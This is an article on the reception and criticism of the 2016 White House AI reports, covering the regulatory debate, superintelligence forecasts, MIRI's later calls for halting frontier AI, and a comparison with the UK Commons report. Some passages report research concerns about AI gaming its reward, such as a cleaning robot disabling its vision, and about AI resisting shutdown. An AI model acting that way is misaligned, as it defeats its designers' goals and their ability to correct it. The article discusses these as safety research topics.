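# Reception and criticism of the Obama administration's 2016 AI reports

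## The three reports and the welcome they received

In the last months of Barack Obama's presidency, the White House published three documents on artificial intelligence (AI). *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (the October report), a policy survey by the National Science and Technology Council with 23 recommendations, came out on 12 October 2016. The *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (the research plan) came out the same day. *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (the December report), which dealt with jobs, followed on 20 December.

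The council coordinates science policy across the federal government. Its Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence, with members from 20 departments and agencies, wrote the October report. Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer, and Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology chaired the subcommittee. The council's subcommittee for computing research wrote the research plan, which gives federal funders seven priorities: long-term research, collaboration between people and AI, ethical and legal questions, safety and security, shared datasets, standards and benchmarks, and the supply of researchers. Staff from five White House offices, including the Council of Economic Advisers, wrote the December report, according to Dworin of the innovation-policy group SSTI.

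Before the October report, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) held five public workshops with universities and other partners. They took place between 24 May and 7 July in Seattle, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh, New York and Washington, DC, and more than 2,000 people attended. OSTP's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) also invited written comments from anyone by 22 July, less than four weeks after the notice appeared. Felten and Lyons (2016) announced the release of the 161 responses on 6 September. Terah Lyons was an OSTP adviser and the subcommittee's executive secretary.

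The council distinguished narrow AI, which handles specific tasks such as playing strategy games, translating or recognising images, from general AI, which did not yet exist and would match a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. The council thought general AI was at least decades away, and that worries about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, should have little effect on current policy.

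The report favored adapting existing rules over writing broad new ones. It said that if existing rules covered a risk, officials should first consider whether those rules were adequate or needed changing. Its example was transport, where regulators were adapting car and aviation rules step by step for self-driving vehicles and drones. Its other recommendations included releasing government data for training AI and teaching ethics in computer science courses.

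### First reactions

Much of the coverage in the following weeks was summary. Most writers who gave an opinion praised the White House either for taking up AI at all or for declining to regulate it broadly.

In *The White House Sizes Up The Future Of Artificial Intelligence*, published in Popular Science the same day as the two October documents, Kelsey Atherton wrote that together they gave "a comprehensive view" of AI's problems and potential. Atherton credited the White House with starting to ask questions but left open whether it had answered them. Atherton was openly doubtful about retraining, one of the remedies in the October report, because someone who matches faces in photographs by hand needs patience and a good memory, but would need years of study to build the software that replaces the job.

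Dave Gershgorn, who covered AI for Quartz, thought the decision on regulation mattered most to researchers. In Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* (2016), a reprint of a World Economic Forum article, he also complained that officials had "punted" most of the bigger questions to future legislators. He noted that the hopeful passages about new jobs relied mainly on macroeconomic forces and hardly at all on specific initiatives.

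Feldman (2016) gave both the warmest praise and the harshest criticism in the trade press. In *White House Ponders the Ramifications of AI*, an article for the supercomputing site TOP500, he called the October report the US government's "first serious examination" of AI. But he devoted most of the article to what he called a "glaring omission", the workers whom AI might displace. He cited a forecast by the research firm Forrester that AI and related technologies would eliminate 16 percent of US jobs over a decade and create only 9 percent. Feldman was right that the report gave the subject little space, since its section on automation and the economy takes up about one page of 48. He acknowledged that this was because the White House had promised a separate study.

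A month later, the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, gave the clearest endorsement of the regulatory position. Its *What's Missing From the White House's Reports on AI* (2016) opens with relief that the administration was not calling for broad regulation, then faults it for paying little attention to entrepreneurs. The Forum was unimpressed by the argument that the country underinvested in basic research, pointing out that people had been saying so since at least 1983 and that companies such as Google and Microsoft were now bringing AI to market. Feldman, who wanted more government action on jobs, agreed with the Forum on this one point because he expected AI to advance "organically", without much help from governments. Both were therefore sceptical of the case for public research funding, which is the whole purpose of the research plan.

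The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of very advanced AI, also endorsed the result, but for a different reason. Its *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called the result "very promising" because the council had recommended research on longer-term capabilities.

Other notices from these weeks were mainly summaries, though they are easy to mistake for approval. Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* gives the federal spending figures, $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015 and about $1.2 billion in 2016, and offers no opinion. Wright and Hager (2016), in *White House OSTP Report*, written for the Computing Community Consortium, a body that promotes computing research, listed the recommendations of most interest to its members, including priority for basic and long-term research.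 They came closest to praise in remarking that the October report highlighted all the themes of the Washington workshop. The Consortium was not really an outside judge, because it had co-hosted that workshop and sent in a comment of its own.

It is less clear whether the privacy group EPIC welcomed the reports. EPIC's *White House Releases Reports on Future of Artificial Intelligence* quotes the council's statement that AI systems must be "open, transparent, and understandable", alongside mentions of EPIC's long campaign for algorithmic transparency and two of its current lawsuits. EPIC was probably pleased, though it did not say so. The quoted statement is weaker than it looks, because it places the duty on "practitioners" and gives agencies nothing to enforce. Recommendation 17 has more substance for a privacy group. Under Recommendation 17, federal agencies would review their grant terms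 to ensure that AI bought by states and cities with federal money to make consequential decisions about individuals is sufficiently transparent and supported by evidence of fairness.

Technology lawyers wrote for clients and mostly described the reports. Morgan Lewis focused on adapting existing rules. Inside Privacy, the blog of the firm Covington & Burling, covered fairness, safety and jobs, but overstated the October report in saying that it called for more AI funding at many agencies, especially those working on poverty. The report noted that the Labor Department had a research budget of $14 million, against more than $30 billion at the National Institutes of Health, but its recommendation only asks the government to "explore ways" of improving key agencies' capacity.

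ZwillGen's *White House Embraces Artificial Intelligence, But Urges Caution in Its Use* (2016) is the most useful of the legal notes because it explains what relying on existing law means for a business. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a company that refuses credit based on a consumer report must tell the customer what information led to the refusal. A company whose AI system has drawn on thousands of data points may be unable to do so, and it could face fines or lawsuits even without a new AI law.

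Companies seem to have said little in public about the October report. Eric Horvitz, who directed a Microsoft research laboratory and had given a keynote at the Washington workshop, testified to a Senate subcommittee seven weeks after publication. In *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2016) asked for public research money, access to government datasets and retraining programmes. All three requests were consistent with the White House's position, but he cited only the workshops and did not assess the report. Before the report came out, IBM published a post about its comment to OSTP, which argued that people must first trust AI and that governments would be "important partners". New (2016), in *The White House Gets It Half Right on Artificial Intelligence*, quoted the director of the Center for Data Innovation, an industry-friendly think tank, as saying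 that the administration had become "progressively more supportive" of AI, but this was in response to the December report.

### Whose view of regulation?

Much of the welcome rested on one sentence on page 17 of the October report, which some readers misattributed. The National Science and Technology Council wrote that the "general consensus" of those who answered the request for information was that broad regulation of AI research or practice "would be inadvisable at this ...". The American Action Forum quoted the second half of the sentence as the administration's own view and welcomed its agreement with the Forum's July comment. Engadget made the same mistake, while the lawyers at Morgan Lewis attributed the view correctly. The council did not present that judgement as its own on that page, but the difference is small in practice because its own advice, one paragraph earlier, was nearly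 the same.

The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) contains the comments, and those from organisations with policy staff show a clear consensus against rushing into new regulation. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade body, said that existing discrimination law already applied to AI and that separate rules were unnecessary. The Computer & Communications Industry Association wanted the government to convene the expert agencies before it considered any new regulation. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, urged restraint until the prospect of harm became realistic. MIRI, though far more worried about the technology than the others, also recommended against "broad regulatory interventions", citing the experts' uncertainty and the good that AI could do in the near future.

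Some respondents disagreed. Three staff members of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory pointed out that a manufacturer's liability for negligence depends on which risks it could foresee. They argued that "we cannot use traditional frameworks" if AI systems behave in ways their makers cannot foresee. Strict liability, which requires no finding of fault, might replace them, though it would leave compensation unsettled. John Watson of Columbus Research, a small AI firm in San Diego, suggested three possible defences against rogue software, including government registration of certain classes of AI developer. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, wanted an international agreement to keep humans in control of weapons. A respondent who signed as "Concerned Truck Driver" wanted to stop the automation of trucking.

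Other groups wanted the government to move fast but didn't specify a law. In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a July comment with the same title as the October report, the Center for Democracy & Technology told the government it "must act quickly" because the technology would spread fast.

A "general consensus" can have a few exceptions, but the council gave no count. Its footnote cites only the September announcement by Felten and Lyons, both officers of the subcommittee that wrote the October report. The White House version of that announcement gives the number and kinds of respondents but no tally of their views. The 161 responses also represent fewer than 161 opinions, since Columbus Research's comment appears twice, one person sent three in a row, and another entry is a joke about artificial overlords. The sentence on page 17 accurately describes what organised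 interests wanted, but it is worth very little as a measure of public opinion.

The overlap with industry's requests goes beyond that sentence. The Computer & Communications Industry Association had asked the government to hire more technical experts and release good public datasets, and both are among the 23 recommendations. The council went further than the trade bodies on the government's own use of AI. The Software & Information Industry Association had called a universal audit requirement for statistical models "too broad" and proposed more discussion. In Recommendation 16, the council told federal agencies to take extra care with systems that help make consequential decisions about individuals, and to have evidence that those systems work and are fair. Private companies making similar decisions remained under existing law, much as the associations had asked.

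### In what sense it was first

Feldman's "first" is too broad, because the administration had already written about part of the subject under the name of big data. The National Science and Technology Council said in its cover letter that it was building on three earlier big data reports, two from 2014 and one from May 2016 on algorithmic systems and civil rights. It described its worries about justice and accountability as "the same concerns voiced previously". Regulators had also acted before October. A federal rule for small drones took effect on 29 August 2016, and the Department of Transportation released its policy on automated vehicles on 20 September.

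A European Parliament committee had a draft on civil law rules for robotics in May 2016. Its best-known idea was that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons" with a separate legal status. The Future of Life Institute cited press coverage of the plan in its comment to OSTP and called any discussion of legal rights for machines premature. The draft was narrower than the October report and closer to legislation than anything in it, but the full Parliament did not vote on a version until February 2017. A British House of Commons committee published its own report on robotics and AI on the same day as the White House. The council listed six governments, from Japan to Poland, with which American officials had already discussed AI.

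The October report seems to have been the first document in which the US federal government covered AI as a whole, from weapons to school curricula, and made recommendations to agencies across the government. That makes it a first national survey. "Framework" better describes the research plan, which gave the agencies that fund AI research a common set of priorities. The plan outlasted the administration that commissioned it. In 2018, officials under the next president asked for comments on how to update it, and the Center for Data Innovation (2018) was among those that replied.

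## The dispute over superintelligence and long-term risk

The October report covers superintelligence in five paragraphs on pages 7 and 8. In them, the National Science and Technology Council wrote that researchers had spent decades trying to reach general AI by extending narrow systems and had made "little headway". The council agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI would not arrive "for at least decades".

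Some people predicted an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one still, until machines are far more intelligent than people. In the dystopian version, the council wrote, humans would at best lose control of their destiny and at worst die out. Many researchers held a more hopeful view, in which AI systems become safe assistants and teammates. In a footnote, the council added that an explosion was far from certain, and that machine intelligence might keep growing gradually even after passing the human level.

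The council concluded that long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy" because the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It said the government should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI was already causing, and pay for research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. The council thought it prudent to give some attention to harmful superintelligence, but said this should not be the "main driver" of policy.

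Decision theorists call this a dominance argument. If one course of action is best however an uncertain question turns out, nobody has to settle that question before acting. The council therefore didn't strictly need a forecast, but it needed one in practice, because advice limited to the "near-to-medium term" is reassuring only if general AI is much further away.

President Obama reasoned similarly in an interview with the magazine Wired, which MIRI quoted at length. He thought general AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and had told his national security team to worry more about nearer dangers. But he thought it somewhat prudent to look for benchmarks that would show general AI approaching, perhaps over three or five decades, so that later generations could "see it coming and figure it out". Recommendations 10 to 12 of the October report applied this idea. A federal subcommittee would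 watch for milestones in AI, the government would monitor progress abroad, and companies would tell officials if a milestone was likely soon.

### Do the forecasts fit together?

The council made or cited several forecasts that don't agree well. The cover letter, signed by Obama's science adviser John Holdren and chief technology officer Megan Smith, calls it "very unlikely" that machines will match or exceed broad human intelligence within 20 years, or by 2036. Footnote 14 gives the range of expert opinion as 2030 to centuries away. On page 23, the council cites a survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in which half of the AI researchers who responded thought general AI at least 50 percent likely by 2040.

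If some experts expected general AI by 2030, 14 years later, "consensus" was too strong a word for the view that it was at least decades off. The survey is compatible with "at least decades", since 2040 was 24 years away, but it is much harder to reconcile with the cover letter, which called general AI by 2036 "very unlikely". For example, a researcher who gave general AI even odds by 2040 and spread that probability evenly over the 24 years would put the chance by 2036 at about 42 percent. To bring it down to 10 percent, a generous reading of "very unlikely", the same researcher would have to place the other 40 percentage points in the last four years. So probably close to half of the people surveyed disagreed with the letter.

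Different definitions may explain part of the gap. In his submission to OSTP, Bostrom described the survey as concerning AI able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. That is a lower bar than the council's "full range of cognitive tasks". The council described the survey as being about "human-level General AI" and did not mention the difference.

The report did warn that all such predictions were highly uncertain. Its footnotes cite the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat people at chess within a decade, though it took 40 years. They also cite a review of 95 predictions about AI, most of which put general AI about 20 years away, and a study of technology forecasts, which found that those looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. The council used this history to warn against optimism, but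 the coin-flip finding is an equally good reason to doubt a confident forecast that something will not happen within 20 years.

### Why the most worried groups approved

MIRI existed because of fears about superintelligence, yet it found this passage promising. Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, also approved of it. MIRI's submission to the consultation explains its reaction. MIRI worried that an AI system might pursue its programmed goal too well when the goal was slightly wrong, not that machines would wake up and rebel. It compared the problem to writing a tax code, where people exploit every gap between what the law rewards and what lawmakers wanted, except that an AI system would act faster and without any goodwill or common sense.

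Since nobody knew when the breakthroughs would come, MIRI wanted technical work to start at once. It divided the work into specifying goals correctly, making systems pursue them reliably, and making systems tolerate their designers' mistakes. The last includes, for example, designing an objective that lets people shut a system down without giving it a reason to cause or prevent the shutdown. MIRI expected this research to do more good than regulation, at least for now.

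The October report included much of what MIRI wanted. The council recommended long-term research and regular surveys of expert opinion. It also quoted a list of open problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others, and cited a MIRI paper on failed AI predictions. The running example in *Concrete Problems* is a cleaning robot that might switch off its own vision if its designers reward it for seeing no mess. MIRI called the policy recommendations on general AI "reasonable" and hoped they would start a deeper conversation.

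MIRI had asked policymakers to encourage AI developers to cooperate, because developers who fear losing a race have more reason to cut corners on safety. None of the 23 recommendations deals with such a race. MIRI did not complain about the omission, perhaps because it had made the request for "the long term".

The other submissions to OSTP show that a group's view of superintelligence was a poor guide to the policy it wanted in 2016. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford thought that advanced AI might pose serious risks to human society, yet called regulation on those grounds "extremely premature and undesirable". Two of the four research topics it wanted funded, reward hacking (a system gaming its own measure of success) and scalable oversight (supervising a system when feedback is scarce), are also on the cleaning-robot list. This overlap is the best evidence for the council's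 argument, because people worried about superintelligence and engineers worried about household robots wanted some of the same research.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society with more than 3,000 members, took the opposite view of the danger, saying that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence and that "false perceptions of threat" should not hold research back. But it also said safety research was urgently needed, and it was more open to limits than Bostrom's institute. It wanted the government to consider restricting the speed and scale of automated decisions in settings such as high-speed trading, where software acts too fast for people to supervise.

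The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, dismissed fears of rogue AI as based on the idea that machines could become sentient. This was a poor rebuttal, since MIRI had explicitly rejected that idea in the same consultation. The Chamber still supported basic research into safety and bias.

The Future of Life Institute went furthest, writing that if AI came to exceed most or all human mental abilities, safety would become a matter of "existential importance". It wanted funders to devote at least 5 percent of AI funding to making systems robust, interpretable, safe and aligned with human values, while the council set no minimum share for this work. Five percent of the roughly $1.2 billion in federal funding for unclassified AI research in 2016 would have been about $60 million.

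### Two different complaints

In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Bill Hibbard (2016) of the University of Wisconsin–Madison thought the council had played down the subject. He criticized a sentence in which the council wrote that many people compared AI's promise to that of mobile computing. He thought the right comparison was the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He argued that the human mind has a physical basis, so technology will eventually produce brains as good and then better, and that these artificial brains could vary in size as much as buildings and ships do. If wealth buys intelligence and intelligence brings wealth, a few very powerful minds would end up making decisions that ordinary people could not follow.

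Hibbard suspected that officials knew all this and had chosen their words to avoid alarming the public. That is hard to believe, because the document mentions human extinction eight pages in. The mobile-computing sentence comes from a passage about AI's benefits, and he did not discuss the paragraphs on superintelligence.

His argument about transparency was stronger. He wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and means of all advanced AI systems, whereas the council's recommendations on consequential decisions covered only federal agencies and the state and local bodies they fund. He answered the objection that openness would help criminals build dangerous AI by arguing that secrecy also protects wrongdoing, since Volkswagen had hidden its cheating on emissions tests in secret software. He also wanted the government to search for powerful AI systems as it does for nuclear weapons.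 In his July submission to OSTP, he had suggested looking for unusual use of energy, computer chips and network bandwidth.

Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo, who had helped to organise the White House workshops, had nearly the opposite worry. In *There is a blind spot in AI research* (Crawford and Calo, 2016), published in Nature the week the October report came out, they argued that fears about the future were distracting researchers from the harm that AI systems were already doing. They cited an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that software used by judges to estimate the risk of reoffending was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag black defendants as white ones.

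Another of Crawford and Calo's examples shows how such errors can arise without any prejudice in the software. A hospital automatically sent pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records of people who had gone on to need further care. A system trained on those records therefore advised doctors to send asthmatics home, although they were at high risk. Crawford and Calo wanted researchers to study the whole setting of a system, including hospital rules and insurance policies, and to ask whether anyone should build it.

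Crawford and Calo criticized the field and the public debate but not the council's wording. The council shared their priorities, and it wanted to start with risks "already seen today" and gave more space to fairness than to superintelligence. Crawford and Calo showed that the present harms were real and that researchers had no agreed way of measuring them. They offered much less evidence that worry about superintelligence had caused the neglect of those harms. They themselves pointed out that many of the researchers who dismissed superintelligence were happy to see barely tested systems go into hospitals and courts.

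### Testing the "same policies" argument

An invented example shows where the council's argument can fail. Suppose a precaution saves $50 for every $1 spent if the fears are justified, and nothing if they are not. A government would pay for it if it knew the fears were justified, but not if it knew they were baseless. A government that doesn't know should pay if it thinks the probability that they are justified is above 2 percent. If even one such precaution exists, the right policy does depend on the fears. The 2 percent threshold is low, since someone who gave general AI even odds of arriving by 2040 would exceed it by believing that its arrival had more than a 4 percent chance of going disastrously wrong.

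Precautions of this kind were proposed in 2016, though none was a pure example. Much of the research that the Future of Life Institute wanted to fund, such as work on interpretability, would have been useful anyway. But the institute's list also included "abstract reasoning about superior agents", which is worth little unless such agents are coming. Hibbard's proposed search for hidden AI systems and a serious effort to prevent a race between developers of superhuman AI would also have been hard to justify on the basis of the AI that existed in 2016.

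The council could have replied that "almost exactly" leaves room for a few small exceptions, and that it was talking about the near to medium term. If a precaution works just as well when taken later, a government can wait, save money and learn more.

Waiting is only safe if the warning comes early enough, and the council gave reasons to doubt that it would. It noted that monitoring would become harder if competition made commercial laboratories more secretive. It also cited researchers' estimate that major advances in computer science take 15 years or more to get from the laboratory to industry. If safety research took that long, it would have had to start by 2015 to be ready for general AI in 2030, the earliest date in footnote 14. This supports the council's decision to recommend long-term research immediately, but it undermines the claim that the fears should have little impact on policy.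 The argument worked for most of what people were asking for in 2016, but it was wrong as a general rule.

### The forecast ten years on

Half of the 20 years have now passed. The forecast could still come true, but "very unlikely" already looks much too confident, and the reasoning behind it has held up poorly. In 2016 the council saw a "broad chasm" between narrow and general AI, and thought each narrow task seemed to need its own methods. Today a single language model can translate, write software and prove theorems. One of the council's suggested milestones was a model that learned to translate English into Spanish and could then quickly pick up Chinese to French, or Russian poetry. Language models passed that point years ago. Another milestone, a robot that could do the full range of routine housework as well as a person, still seems some way off.

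Recent results go well beyond those milestones. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. AI has also begun to do AI research, the first step in the intelligence explosion scenario. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its own models, that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February.

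But AI still falls short of the council's definition of general AI. Epoch AI (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. One achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and the other 2 percent. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. The chasm they describe is in a different place from the one the council saw. Open-ended work is a large part of the "full range of cognitive tasks", so if progress on it stays slow, the cover letter could still prove right about 2036.

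These three researchers also come closest today to defending the council's approach. They call AI transformative and take the automation of AI research seriously, but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence. They expect the speed of AI's effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change, and they want institutional reform and a society better able to withstand harm.

### How MIRI changed its mind

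MIRI has moved a long way from its 2016 position. In the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, it said policy and communications would probably take priority over research from then on. *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024) explained that the institute had become more pessimistic about anyone solving the alignment problem (getting advanced AI to pursue the goals people intend) in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. A month later, *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) said the aim was to persuade the major powers to shut that development down worldwide.

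In November 2025 MIRI's governance team published a draft agreement that governments might sign, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposed halting dangerous advances in AI until development could continue without catastrophic risk. According to MIRI's announcement, the agreement would mainly do this by limiting the scale of AI training and restricting some kinds of research. The same month, a comment on the team's website described the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US bill, as "an exciting step". In a May 2026 summary of the agreement, MIRI wrote that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe".

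MIRI's 2016 submission had already said that good policy should "first and foremost" make sure that people deployed transformative AI with care, "rather than in fear or haste". MIRI has since become less confident that technical research will be ready in time. It found the council's recommendations reasonable in 2016, but now campaigns for a worldwide limit on AI training, the kind of policy that the council's argument left out. Such a limit may be essential if the fears are justified, but would be a very expensive mistake if they are unfounded.

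## The charge of vagueness and the comparison with the UK Parliament's report

In *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"*, Alan Bundy (2017) recommended the October report to anyone who wanted a balanced account of AI and its ethical, economic and social problems. He welcomed the council's decision to set superintelligence aside, but complained that the council had avoided some of the harder near-term issues or left them for others to consider. His examples included how machines should explain their decisions, how companies collect personal data, and what to do about autonomous weapons.

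Bundy pointed out that doctors are professionally responsible for their decisions, so they cannot accept a machine's diagnosis without some account of the reasoning. He wrote that the council had not discussed how to solve this problem. That is too strong, because page 32 of the October report describes several ways to make an opaque system accountable. Testers can watch how it behaves in real use, or feed it invented cases and see how its answers change. Its makers can publish details of the design so that outsiders can copy and study it. The council also mentioned research into models that people can interpret. But the two kinds of testing show what a system does and not why, so they would be little help to a doctor who needs to know the reasoning behind a diagnosis.

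Bundy was right about private data. Only two of the 23 recommendations mention privacy. Under one, the Department of Transportation would work on sharing more data, "consistent with consumer privacy", and under the other, schools and universities would teach about privacy. Neither would limit what Google or Facebook could collect. Bundy acknowledged that the president's science advisers had written about privacy in 2014.

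His complaint about weapons was half right. He was wrong that the council had left the subject to a follow-on report, since it had promised no such report. It spent more than a page on weapons and described a 2012 Defense Department directive that requires senior officials to approve any weapon that can select and attack people by itself, both before formal development and before it enters service. But the council did not say whether the country should build such weapons. In Recommendation 23, it asked the government to finish a single policy on them but did not say what the policy should be.

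Bundy was mistaken in one of his smaller complaints, that the council had said nothing about people's tendency to assume that a champion Go program could also drive a car. In footnote 14, the council called it "tempting but incorrect" to extrapolate from skill at one task to much broader abilities. Bundy also feared a period of mass unemployment, but the council had left most of that subject to the December report.

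### Counting the recommendations

One test of the charge of vagueness is how many of the 23 recommendations name a responsible body, a deadline or a sum of money. Six name a body. Three of these assign work to the council's own subcommittees, one to the Executive Office of the President, and two to the Department of Transportation, the only department outside the White House structure with a task of its own. Another 13 address the federal government or its agencies in general, and four are mainly for those outside government, such as companies and universities.

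Only one recommendation has a deadline, and none includes a sum of money, not even Recommendation 8, on investing in an automated air traffic management system, or Recommendation 13, in favour of a "steady increase" in research spending.

Recommendation 15 is the most specific. It called for the Executive Office of the President to publish a second report, on AI and jobs, by the end of 2016, and the report came out 11 days before that deadline. It was also the easiest to carry out, because the White House was assigning itself a task it had already announced in the cover letter. At the other extreme, Recommendation 1 encourages private and public institutions "to examine whether and how they can responsibly leverage AI", which is too vague for anyone to show that an institution had failed to do it.

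The count makes some recommendations look vaguer than they are and others more specific. Recommendation 17 names no agency, but any agency that pays for state or local AI systems could tell that the recommendation applied to it, and had a definite task, which was to review the terms of its grants. Recommendation 9 names the Department of Transportation but only tells it to "continue" developing rules it was already working on.

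The council had a good excuse for leaving out sums of money, since Congress decides federal spending and Obama had only 100 days left in office. Its failure to name who would do the work is harder to excuse, because with so many agencies on the subcommittee, the authors were well placed to know.

The same test can be applied to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), the British report published on the same day. It ends with eight numbered conclusions. Four recommend action, and together they make three demands: a strategy for digital skills, a standing Commission on AI, and a leadership council for robotics that would help to write a national strategy. None of the demands includes a sum of money or a date, and the closest any comes to a deadline is "without further delay". But anyone could check later whether the government had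 met each demand, which is not true of much of the American list.

The council was advising an administration to which it belonged, whereas the committee was a cross-party group of MPs who could not spend money or give orders but could question the government and expect a formal reply. The committee took up the subject because the government could not produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. It could also embarrass ministers. When it asked why the robotics leadership council that a minister had promised in March 2015 did not exist, the government answered that "things have moved on since then". The White House was unlikely to write about itself in this way. The committee could also make specific recommendations more easily because it would not have to fund them.

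### The comparison by Cath and colleagues

*Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society'* (Cath, Wachter and colleagues, 2017), by five researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, is the most detailed comparison of the first government reports. They asked three questions about the October report, the Commons report and a draft from the European Parliament: what a good society with AI would look like; what governments, companies and researchers should each do to bring it about; and where the recommendations need improvement.

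Cath and colleagues thought the council relied too heavily on industry, both to develop AI and to decide what counts as good AI. They argued that self-regulation tends to favour companies' aims over everyone else's. Their example was the Partnership on AI, which technology companies had launched in September 2016, though they acknowledged that the October report does not explicitly mention it. Recommendation 12 would have been better evidence, because it called for companies to report their progress to the government, but no law would have required them to. Cath and colleagues also disliked the plan to adapt existing rules, which they compared to fitting "new round pegs into old square holes".

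Cath and colleagues also criticized the council for expecting transparency to solve many ethical problems while recommending no method for achieving it, apart from voluntary standards and more research. This is a more careful version of Bundy's complaint, and it is correct, because the methods on page 32 are not in the recommendations. They noted that the research plan goes further. It makes the same point about doctors as Bundy and says that researchers must develop systems that can explain their results. They also asked who would have the authority to declare a dataset unbiased, which the council did not answer, although it wanted better and more open data.

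Finally, they complained that the council had no overall vision of the society it wanted. They said the same of the British and European texts, but conceded that none of the three may have been meant to provide one. This criticism is hard to test, and it is odd that they faulted a government for vagueness when their own remedy is not much more definite. They proposed an independent international council on AI and data ethics, guided by the idea of human dignity, and admitted that many people consider dignity an empty concept. They gave no budget or timetable for the new council, though an academic article does not need to include them.

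They also praised the White House for wanting a more diverse AI workforce and for making excellent use of public workshops and the request for information. In their view, only the Americans backed their recommendations with a detailed research strategy. The British report had no strategic plan for following up its recommendations.

The European draft, from the Parliament's legal affairs committee, was the most interventionist of the three. It proposed a European agency for robotics and AI, a register of smart robots, a non-binding ethical charter, and possibly compulsory insurance. Businesses would have to disclose how much they saved in social security contributions by using robots instead of people. But the draft dealt with AI mainly as a component of robots, so it left out software that isn't part of a robot, such as a program that decides who gets a loan.

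Cath and colleagues wrongly dated the Commons report to 13 October; it came out on 12 October, according to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* page. They also wrongly suggested that the three texts might have been prepared independently. The Commons committee mentioned the White House workshops and the review *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* in paragraph 9, and cited the European draft in paragraph 64.

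The committee could not have copied the October report, since it approved its own text on 13 September, a month before the White House published. But the Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence gave evidence to both inquiries, and both reports cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The two reports may agree in places because both inquiries heard from some of the same people.

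### Five points of comparison

The two reports are nearly identical on regulation. The Commons committee wrote that it was "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations for this nascent field", which is close to what the council had heard from American commenters. Cath and colleagues credited the committee with calling for new regulatory frameworks, but the passage they cited describes what witnesses wanted. The committee itself asked for careful scrutiny to begin at once and for a Commission to advise on any regulation needed, including "limits" to the progress of AI. The October report has no equivalent to this last idea.

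The committee made no concrete recommendation on transparency based on the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's data law, although Cath and colleagues credited it with one and thought it had gone further than the Americans as a result. In paragraph 46 it reported that from 2018 the law would give people affected by automated decisions a "right to explanation", and that nobody knew whether this would apply in Britain after the vote to leave the Union. Its conclusions only list transparency among the issues that need monitoring. The council's recommendation that agencies use their grant terms to require "sufficiently transparent" results is more specific than anything the committee asked for.

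Cath and colleagues made the same kind of error about weapons. They presented the view that existing humanitarian law was enough as the Commons report's position, but the committee was quoting a British government statement to a United Nations meeting. They also credited the committee with suggesting that the government explain how humans would stay in control, but that suggestion came from Article 36, a campaign group that gave evidence. None of the committee's eight conclusions mentions weapons, while the council made a thin recommendation about them.

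The committee had more to say about funding, most of it discouraging. Government advisers had calculated in 2015 that the European Union supplied 80 percent of the funding for British research on robotics and autonomous systems, and the country had just voted to leave. Witnesses said that South Korea had been investing about $100 million a year in robotics for a decade. In 2015 companies had installed 2,400 robots in Britain and 75,000 in China. Yet the committee proposed no figure, and instead asked the government to write a strategy setting out its financial support. The Americans did not name a figure for future spending either, but they had published a research plan. The nearest British document was a 2014 robotics strategy, written by academics and industrialists, which the government had never formally adopted.

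The committee was much less definite than the council about general AI. It noted a continuing debate about when general AI might arrive and whether it was possible. It also quoted a warning by the physicist Stephen Hawking and others that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "potentially our worst mistake ever". In the press release, which WiredGov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016) reproduced, the interim chair Tania Mathias said only that AI had "some way to go" before it resembled the robots in Star Wars. The committee avoided overconfidence by making no forecast and drawing no conclusion, whereas the council gave readers a forecast and an argument that they could check and dispute.

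### The Commission on Artificial Intelligence

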